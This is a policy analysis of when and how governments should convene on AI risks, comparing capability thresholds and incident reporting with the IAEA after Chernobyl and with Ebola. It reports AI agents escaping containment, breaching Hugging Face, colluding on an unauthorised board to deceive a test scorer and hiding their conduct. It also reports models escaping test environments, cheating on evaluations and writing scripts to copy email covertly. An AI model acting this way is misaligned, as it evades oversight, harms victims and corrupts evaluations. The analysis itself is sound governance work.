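Governments have been working on risk thresholds since at least May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. More than two years later, the Call referred to thresholds without specifying any.

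Glenn's presentation includes a possible trigger for convening states, a rule for when to shut a system down that he attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. The system must be able to improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. The rule is easy to understand but hard to apply. For example, an agent that rents a server with its operator's credit card has arguably acquired resources, but few people would think that warrants a meeting of ministers.

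A threshold for shutting systems down would also be too high for convening states. If governments met only after a system satisfied all four conditions, they would have no time to discuss what to do. The threshold for a meeting should therefore be well below any level at which they would want to shut a system down. A lower threshold should also be easier for governments to accept, because it would only oblige them to talk.

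### An illustration: a threshold for hacking

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. Suppose governments are concerned about AI hacking and set a threshold for it. A model crosses the threshold if, without human help, it takes control of a simulated bank's network in at least five out of ten attempts, each limited to 24 hours.

Negotiators would argue about several decisions in even this short rule. A model that succeeds four times in ten is hardly safe, and one that needs 30 hours could be as dangerous as one that needs 20. The result would also depend on the software tools and computing power the testers provided. Such a test may not measure real danger, but the rule would at least have to specify the testing conditions so that two laboratories could compare their results.

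The developer would normally see the first result, because it tests its models while building them. The rule could give the developer two days to inform its government, whose AI safety institute would then have ten days to repeat the test. This process would rely on a government that might favor the developer out of national pride or concern for its share price. A second country's institute could check the result, but it would need access to the model, and each additional copy or connection would create another way to steal it.

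Someone would then have to declare that the model had crossed the threshold. The institution's head could do this alone, as WHO's Director-General does for disease outbreaks, and would face similar pressure from the country concerned. A vote of the member states would spread the responsibility but take longer. Alternatively, the rule could require a declaration within two days whenever two institutes had obtained the same result. A government that wanted to prevent a meeting would then focus on delaying the tests.

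With no delays, the declaration would come 14 days after the developer's result. If the rule required a meeting within another seven days, ministers would meet by day 21. That is about as fast as a special session that goes smoothly, and the members would not have to be persuaded first.

Attendance is harder to guarantee, because a state that has not joined the institution has no duty to come. If the developer were American and the United States stayed away, ministers from 32 countries could end up discussing a model that none of them could inspect or restrict. They could press the company through their markets, perhaps by refusing to let it sell a model it would not explain. This would work better for the European Union than for a small country with few customers.

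The ministers would also need options to choose from, such as asking the developer to delay the model's release until software companies had repaired the weaknesses the model had found, or to let banks and hospitals use it first to test their own defences. But if the company could release the model on day 15, most of these options would be gone by the time the ministers met. The rule would therefore need to bar release from the developer's first result until the end of the meeting. Companies would object to waiting three weeks while a rival caught up, although the rival would face the same wait when its own model crossed the threshold.

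A rival's model might cross the same threshold a month later, and several others might follow within the year. States would not want a summit for each one. It would make more sense for them to meet for the first model, agree on safeguards for every later model at that level, and then set a new threshold for the next meeting.

In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was testing them, which suggests that a test could cause harm at the same time as it reveals the danger. Governments would therefore also need a lower warning level, which a model would reach before testing it became risky.

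### Chernobyl and the atomic agency

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has also said the world may need a similar body for AI. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material and sets safety standards, and it convened its member states after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

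A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination on their shoes and clothing, and that evening the Soviet Union admitted there had been an accident. In a televised speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system and a special conference of the IAEA.

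Experts drafted two conventions in Vienna in July and August. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, opened a special session on 24 September and adopted both conventions two days later, 153 days after the explosion. One, which took effect on 27 October, requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect them. The other sets out how states can request and provide help.

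This was unusually fast for binding law. The Security Council took just as long to agree on its COVID-19 resolution, which mainly requested a ceasefire. It helped that the IAEA was almost 30 years old, had a staff and counted both superpowers as members. Its experts had also written voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and notification in 1984 and 1985, following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Governments had been unwilling to turn the guidelines into treaties before Chernobyl, but the texts were ready when they changed their minds.

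The preparation is the part of this history most useful to the Call's supporters. If states had an agreed draft on AI incidents, they could adopt it quickly after a serious incident, even if none of them wanted to sign it now.

However, Chernobyl is a poor precedent for capability thresholds. Governments met because a reactor had exploded and contaminated much of Europe. The IAEA's statute allows a special session at the request of its governing board or a majority of its members, so calling one was a political decision, much as it would be at the UN. Other countries could also measure the fallout on their own territory, whatever the Soviet government said, but they have no similar way to detect a company's test result.

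The IAEA's inspections offer a closer parallel. Inspectors plan their checks so that they would notice in time if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material went missing. This is roughly the amount from which a state could make a nuclear bomb, or eight kilograms for plutonium. A country may legally own far more, provided that the inspectors can account for it. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's governing board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Even in this system, governments decide whether to report a violation, while inspectors use the number to plan their checks.

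The inspectors can do this work because states have signed agreements that let them in, and no comparable agreement covers AI laboratories. The IAEA also took more than three years to create, from President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its creation in July 1957. Spielkamp's warning that an AI agreement would take years is therefore realistic, even if the leading powers supported one.

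### Warnings without a new institution

The Chernobyl convention on notification resembles the Call's request for shared incident reports more than the institution the Call proposes. A reporting treaty would need to define a serious incident, but it would not need a list of capability thresholds. Governments and companies have already started on smaller versions of the idea.

In the Paris Call for AI Security of November 2026, companies promised to give early warnings, allow some independent testing and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the signatories as Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, though Macron's own count was higher. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. But Finland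 and Norway now have a commitment from some of the main developers to warn them, which could be the starting point for a rule on when their group should meet.

In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for their governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, so that an accident or misunderstanding would not grow into a security crisis. By mid-November the mechanism was still not in operation, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

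This mechanism would include the United States and China, the two countries missing from the Call for Control, so it could carry warnings about most frontier models, but only between those two governments. Under the 1986 convention, a state must also notify the IAEA, which informs its other members. Without a similar duty for AI, other governments, such as those of Kenya or Barbados, might learn of a dangerous incident only when their own systems failed.

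## How do AI capability risks differ from an outbreak in evidence and urgency?

Doctors can examine and count the patients in an outbreak, but the only evidence of a dangerous AI capability may be a test result on a company's computers. Governments meeting on AI therefore start with less evidence than they would have for a disease, and most of it comes from the companies that build the systems.

| | Outbreak | AI capability risk |
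|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Patients, deaths and laboratory samples | Test results, and incidents such as break-ins |
| Who can observe it | Local clinics first, then any laboratory that has a sample | The developer first, then outsiders it admits, and victims if an incident reaches them |
| Who must report it | The state, to WHO | The developer, to a regulator, in a few jurisdictions |
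| How others confirm it | A second laboratory repeats the test | A second evaluator repeats the test, if it has access to the model |
| How experts forecast it | From case counts and known routes of infection | From trends in test results, and by judgement |

### Cases and capabilities

Health officials count cases in an outbreak using a case definition, the conditions a patient must meet. In West Africa in 2014, a suspected case of Ebola was broadly a person with a fever who also had other typical symptoms or a known contact with the disease. A probable case was a suspected case that a clinician had assessed, or a person who had died after contact with a confirmed patient. A confirmed case had tested positive in a laboratory. By 14 September, WHO knew of 4,507 confirmed and probable cases, of which 1,432 were probable, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Officials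 could act on the uncertain cases and still report how many there were.

AI has no agreed equivalent, and the evidence comes from tests and incidents. In a test, a developer gives a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and records how often it succeeds. Outside evaluators run similar tests when a developer lets them. These evaluators include government AI safety institutes and METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. An incident is something a system has done in the real world, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

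The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a rough case definition for AI. Its online monitor separates "incidents", in which an AI system has caused harm, from "hazards", in which it could have. The monitor's entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), classes it as an incident because the harm had already happened. But the monitor relies on press coverage, so it misses whatever companies keep secret.

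An AI capability that nobody has used is more like a virus in a laboratory freezer than an outbreak. Nobody is ill, so counting patients would not show how dangerous the virus is, and outsiders can assess it only if the laboratory lets them in.

Even the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had escaped their test environments three times. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and Meta each disclosed further incidents in early August. Agents may have become more dangerous that summer, or companies may have started checking their records. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a country expands its testing, but they can check what share of tests are positive.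 Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many test runs they checked.

### Which laws require a report

States have a legal duty to report serious outbreaks to WHO, though they sometimes do so late. No treaty creates a similar duty for AI, but a few laws require developers to inform a regulator.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers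 have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

How much regulators learn depends on how a reportable incident is defined. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, but they tried to hide their conduct. Because they were taking a test of hacking skill at the time, lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition applied.

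These laws also give regulators some evidence about capabilities before anything goes wrong. In California, the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Companies that follow the European code give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. But neither regulator has a duty to share any of this with countries such as Kenya or Barbados, or with the UN.

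Companies also disclose incidents voluntarily. In September, OpenAI announced a new system for doing so and described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. This seems to go beyond what any law required, but companies can end voluntary disclosure at any time.

### Who detected the attack on Hugging Face

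Hugging Face detected an intrusion into part of its working systems before the developer of the AI involved did. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had already concluded that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible. It had used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data, it did not yet know that the agents were its own. One of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day its staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026) gives this timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and reports that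 the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A stricter reporting law would not have shortened that week. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so it would have started on about 20 July, as would a one-hour deadline. Better monitoring inside the company would have helped more. It also mattered that the victim was a technology company with its own AI specialists. A small hospital might have taken much longer to notice an intruder and might never have worked out that it was an AI agent.

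OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another American group that studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had gone on to join the attack.

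The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automated scorer worked. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents could already produce the answers, Forlini reports, and most of their effort went into convincing the scorer that they had found them honestly. A company can prevent the theft of answers by storing them more securely, but agents that work together to mislead their testers also cast doubt on the test results.

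The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and METR made clear that it was not a comprehensive search for root causes, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. But they were there at OpenAI's invitation, much as WHO's investigators depend on a government's consent.

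### The Scientific Panel's brief on loss of control

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

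The first of the panel's two readings of the attack is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity while its agents' abilities were growing faster than its safeguards. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. On this reading, a company could fix each of these without new science.

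The more serious interpretation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Repairing the network would not change those goals. Making the agents more capable could make matters worse, because better planning would also help them pursue bad goals. The panel does not know whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

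*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It does not predict that one will happen, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassurance either. It describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations. It also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

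These conclusions are careful for a brief about one attack, but the press release goes further in claiming that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at one company, where several ordinary protections failed together, is weak evidence for such a general claim, though the cases at Anthropic and Meta add some support. The panel also relied on other people's accounts of the attack.

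Some specialists think the incidents prove less than this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the scenario in which AI quickly becomes too intelligent to control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He also suspected companies of exaggerating their systems' abilities to attract investment and influence regulation. Stuart Russell, by contrast, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. They may disagree more about what counts as loss of control than about the facts. OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time in July but then regained it, which would not be possible in the scenario Thickstun described.

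### Why a capability threshold is hard to verify

An AI test result is harder to check independently than an Ebola diagnosis, which a second laboratory can check because a blood sample can be sent there and the method is public. A second evaluator can check an AI test only if the developer grants access to the model, and the evaluators may still disagree about how to score the result.

OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are. On 1 September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI both defined the level and decided that Astra met it. The company has a commercial reason to rate a model too low, because a high rating limits what it can sell. But if Thickstun is right about publicity, a frightening rating is also an advertisement. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the rating errs in one direction and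 correct for it. Another developer with an equally capable model might also use different levels or publish no rating.

METR's work shows that results can depend heavily on scoring even when the evaluator is independent. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the July attack. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

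Suppose governments had agreed to meet when a model's horizon reached 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol was far below that threshold by the lower estimate and several times above it by the higher one. The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower, or roughly four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule would move the meeting by about a year and a half.

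There is a case for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But a real attacker would not care how a model got into a bank, so counting all cheating as failure could understate the danger. Governments could choose one rule in advance, but they would still have to trust that the model had not recognised the test and behaved differently. Evaluators have had more reason to worry about that since July.

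The science of testing AI systems is unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists system evaluations and loss-of-control risk assessment as research priorities. That month, the UN's panel noted that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

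### A trial that found little help for novices

A strong test score does not always mean that a model is dangerous in practice. Models have done well on written virology questions, which led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this fear in a laboratory.

One study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with almost 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

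The trial is good evidence against these models being able to turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again not significantly. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The trial also does not show what an experienced biologist could do with the same models.

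The trial's age also limits its usefulness as evidence. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and companies had released more capable models by the time the results appeared. A careful trial takes months to recruit for, run and analyse, and newer models can replace the ones it tested in that time. Ebola also changes as it spreads, but a laboratory result from August is still a good guide to the virus in September.

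A government that relied on written tests alone might therefore have called a meeting about a danger smaller than it looked. One that relied on the trial might now be reassured by evidence about models that few people still use. Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN's panel with Bengio, similarly said in July that evidence for policymakers often comes too late. The panel includes a finding only when it has broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule protects the panel's credibility but makes the newest evidence the least likely to appear in its reports.

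### Early outbreak data are also poor

The comparison so far overstates the evidence available in an outbreak, because officials seldom have good numbers at the start. In September 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, expected about 8,000 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of the month, or as many as 21,000 after correcting for unreported cases, according to its *Questions and Answers*. The true number could thus have been more than two and a half times the reported one.

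A correction factor does not fully solve this. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* examined deaths outside hospitals in Sierra Leone and found that reporting varied considerably between districts and improved over time. When reporting improves, an epidemic can seem to grow faster than it does. Laboratory tests can also mislead, as the early negative results did in Congo in 2026.

Some AI incidents are visible outside company records. A victim can detect an attack, as Hugging Face did, and investigators can then work backwards from the damage. AI incidents therefore differ from disease outbreaks much less than unused capabilities do.

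Near misses fall in between. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts meant to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, the Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI was uncertain why it had written them. No outsider could have discovered this, because nothing had left the company. A rough equivalent in public health is a laboratory accident that infects nobody, which also tends to become known only if the laboratory reports it.

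### How forecasters work

Epidemiologists forecast Ebola from the number of cases, how quickly that number is growing and how the virus spreads. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC estimated that, without further intervention or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting.

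The epidemic was far smaller than projected. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* reports that WHO had recorded 28,646 cases in ten countries by the end of March 2016. The gap between estimated and reported cases was greatest in Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) lists about 226,000 cases there by 27 December 2014 under the CDC's method, compared with 8,012 reported by officials. In Sierra Leone, the 9,409 reported cases exceeded an initial estimate of about 7,600.

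The Liberian figure described a future in which nobody did anything more, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. In fact, burial teams, treatment centres and changes in how families cared for the sick all reduced transmission. Because epidemiologists understand how the virus spreads, they could also estimate how many patients had to be isolated to make the epidemic shrink.

AI forecasters have a trend in capabilities but no comparable theory of how it leads to harm. The UN panel reported in July that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, but that shortages of energy and good data might slow the growth, according to The Straits Times. Some organisations put the doubling time for task length at about four months. Extending the trend gives a rough idea of what future models will be able to do, but the number of people they will hurt also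 depends on who can use them, what safeguards they have and how well banks and hospitals defend themselves. Forecasters have to judge these factors for themselves, so well-informed people reach very different conclusions from the same trend.

### What grows during a delay

Doubling times provide a way to compare how much an outbreak and AI capabilities grow during a delay. If something doubles every *T* days and governments wait *t* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*T*.

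In *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, the WHO Ebola Response Team estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 23.6 days in 2014. At that rate, cases would grow by a factor of 3.4 in six weeks (42 days, or 1.78 doublings). The table repeats the calculation for three delays from the UN's record: about six weeks between WHO's Ebola declaration and the Security Council's resolution, ten months between WHO's COVID-19 declaration and the special session on the pandemic, and 17 months between the Council's first two meetings on AI.

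| Delay | Ebola cases, doubling every 23.6 days | AI task length, doubling every 4 months | AI task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 months | About 7,600 times | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 17 months | About 4 million times | 19 times | 5.4 times |

The larger Ebola figures are arithmetic projections that could not have happened. A thousand cases growing 7,600-fold would be 7.6 million, more than the population of Liberia. Growth slows long before that, as people change their behaviour or the virus runs out of people to infect. Liberia's epidemic ended with 10,675 reported cases. Small errors in the doubling time also have a larger effect as the delay lengthens. The WHO team's range was 20.2 to 28.2 days, which puts the ten-month multiplier anywhere from about 1,800 to 34,000.

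Task length does not measure danger. A model that can work on a task for twice as long is not twice as harmful, and a small improvement could matter enormously if it were the last step needed for a serious attack. The Ebola column counts people who are already ill, while the AI columns measure an ability that a model's owners may use to write software or do their accounts, so the two cannot be ranked against each other.

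The calculation still helps in judging the common argument that the UN must meet on AI within days because the technology is moving so fast. Even at the faster rate, AI task length takes ten months to double 2.5 times, while Liberia's epidemic did so in 59 days. By this measure, six weeks of preparation would make little difference, but a gap of 17 months would leave ministers discussing badly outdated models.

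Days could matter for other reasons, for example if a company were about to release a dangerous model or an attack were under way. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack within hours of one of them finding a way in, and the attack was over in about three days. Even the UN's fastest procedure would not have helped, because governments would first have needed to know about the attack, and OpenAI itself did not know until a week after it ended.

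### Before the harm or after it

The main argument for meeting before AI causes serious harm is that the harm could be sudden or permanent. An epidemic usually begins with a few patients, who serve as a warning to everyone else, but a dangerous AI capability could reach millions of users on the day a company releases a model. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Nobody can recall a pathogen that someone makes with a model's help, either.

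Bengio argued in July that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This does not make a catastrophe likely, but even a small chance of one could justify a meeting that would reduce the risk, because a meeting costs very little compared with the damage it might help prevent.

One argument for waiting is that false alarms do harm. A threshold based on a scoring rule will sometimes trigger unnecessary meetings of ministers, and after two or three of these the ministers might send their deputies. Whoever raised the alarm could also face criticism, as WHO did over influenza in 2009. If developers exaggerate what their models can do, as Thickstun suspects, governments could also end up giving the companies publicity.

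A more serious difficulty is that loss of control over AI has no agreed remedy. When the Security Council met on Ebola in 2014, doctors already knew what would work, and the Council could ask states for the people and equipment to do it. Ministers meeting on loss of control could not do the same, because nobody yet has a proven fix for agents that form their own goals and conceal them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's panel, said that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offered a start but might not be enough as agents become more capable. Ordinary security work would have helped with the weaknesses that allowed the July attack, but companies can do that work without a summit.

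Forecasts differ too much to settle the timing. Even the panel's range of four to seven months makes a large difference over a 17-month delay. Opinions about harm vary even more. A government that expects disaster within two years and one that expects an ordinary technology with ordinary faults will not agree on the date or purpose of a meeting.

These objections are strongest against expensive or irreversible decisions, such as halting the development of a technology that also has large benefits. They are much weaker against an agreement on what counts as an incident, who must report it and which official in each country is the point of contact. States would need those arrangements whether the pessimists or the sceptics are right, and they can make them without knowing how to fix a misaligned agent.

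Waiting also improves the evidence only if somebody collects it. Health ministries learned more about Ebola each week in 2014 because clinics and laboratories kept sending reports, however incomplete. The most detailed outside account of the July attack exists because OpenAI chose to admit three investigators for six days. Another developer could refuse, and governments that had waited would then have little more evidence than when they started.

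## Should the UN be the body that convenes states on AI?

Nearly every government that has taken a position accepts that states should talk about AI risks. Even the United States, the firmest opponent of a larger role for the UN, spoke at the Security Council in September 2026. Governments disagree mainly about what the talks may lead to, and so about who should run them.

### The American case for national control

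Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Few governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. Kratsios wanted the UN to help countries build that expertise by sharing good practice, and to let them set their own rules.

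MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also made a democratic argument, saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. At the New Delhi AI summit in February, he had said that governance "must be local" because it has to serve particular people's needs, according to New India Abroad. A national parliament can repeal a bad AI law within months, but nearly 200 governments would take far longer to repeal a bad global rule, and everyone would be subject to it in the meantime.

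The American position leaves room for some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in working with other countries on some issues and said talks with allies about responding to certain security threats were continuing.

The case for national control is weakest when harm crosses a border. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June reached non-public files. Australia can punish hacking and restrict what OpenAI sells there, but it cannot decide how a company in California tests its agents. It needs either American cooperation or an international rule for that. Kratsios offered only cooperation, and Washington could withdraw it.

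### China's support for the UN

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopolies to keep their technological lead and of pressing other countries to choose sides. He argued that this would lead to incompatible systems and fragmented standards that endanger everyone, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His point about standards is a good one, because if American and Chinese laboratories measured danger differently, neither government could easily interpret a warning from the other.

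China also has an interest in moving the argument to the UN, because the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips and many developing countries share China's dislike of technology monopolies. Fu's worry about incompatible standards would be reasonable whoever raised it. But China did not sign the Call for Control, and supporting oversight in general is easier than letting foreign evaluators into a Chinese laboratory.

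China also pursues AI governance outside the UN. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it held its own high-level meeting on AI governance there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) presents the meeting as part of a collective international response.

Russia wants a narrower form of UN dialogue. Its representative told the Council that each state should decide its own controls and that talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, Xinhua reports. Under those conditions one government could block any text, and companies would have little part in writing it.

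### A vote for countries that build no frontier models

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned the Assembly that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave countries dependent on foreign rules. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

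The case for the UN is that every member state has an equal vote in the General Assembly. Belize has the same vote there as the United States, but it has no seat of its own in the G20 and attends an AI summit only if the host invites it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained in September that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

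However, a vote in the Assembly does not give a country a say in AI companies' decisions. Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both, but small island states have had far more influence over the text of the 2015 Paris Agreement than over the largest polluters. They helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the agreement, but global emissions continued to rise and the United States left the agreement twice.

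### Common standards and independent oversight

Guterres and the Call for Control support independent evaluation because developers, and the countries that host them, profit from favourable test results. Common test methods would also let a ministry with no AI specialists use another country's findings without repeating the tests.

In Bridgetown, Guterres said that he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming a "one-size-fits-all model", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This answers part of the American objection, since each country would keep its own legislature and rules. The objection to oversight remains, because an evaluator with the power to enter a laboratory begins to resemble the regulator that Washington rejects.

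Some European governments also want common rules but disagree about where to negotiate them. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, told the Council that states should write them within the UN. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. In his speech, he also asked for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and stronger defences against attacks (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

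### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions about AI. He asked for international standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, ways for states to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

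These requests fit the companies' interests. A rule that binds every developer removes the advantage a rival gains by skipping a test, and large companies can pay for testing more easily than small ones. The requests may still be sincere, but governments should consult smaller developers and outside researchers before they adopt a standard that the biggest companies helped to write.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A global standard that made every model refuse hacking work could therefore hinder the victims of an attack as well as the attackers. Delangue also wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, and argued that concentrated control of AI was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs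 Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

### Four alternatives

The table compares the UN's main alternatives by what each could do in the first days after a serious incident.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it could do within days | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Two governments | Pass a warning between officials | Announced in September, still under development in mid-November |
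| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Hold a call between leaders, if the main members agree | Britain leads it in 2027, with a summit in Manchester in December |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Very little, because hosts fix the dates months ahead | Next summit in Switzerland in June 2027 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Compare findings and repeat tests, if developers give access | Renamed in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator |

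### The US-China channel

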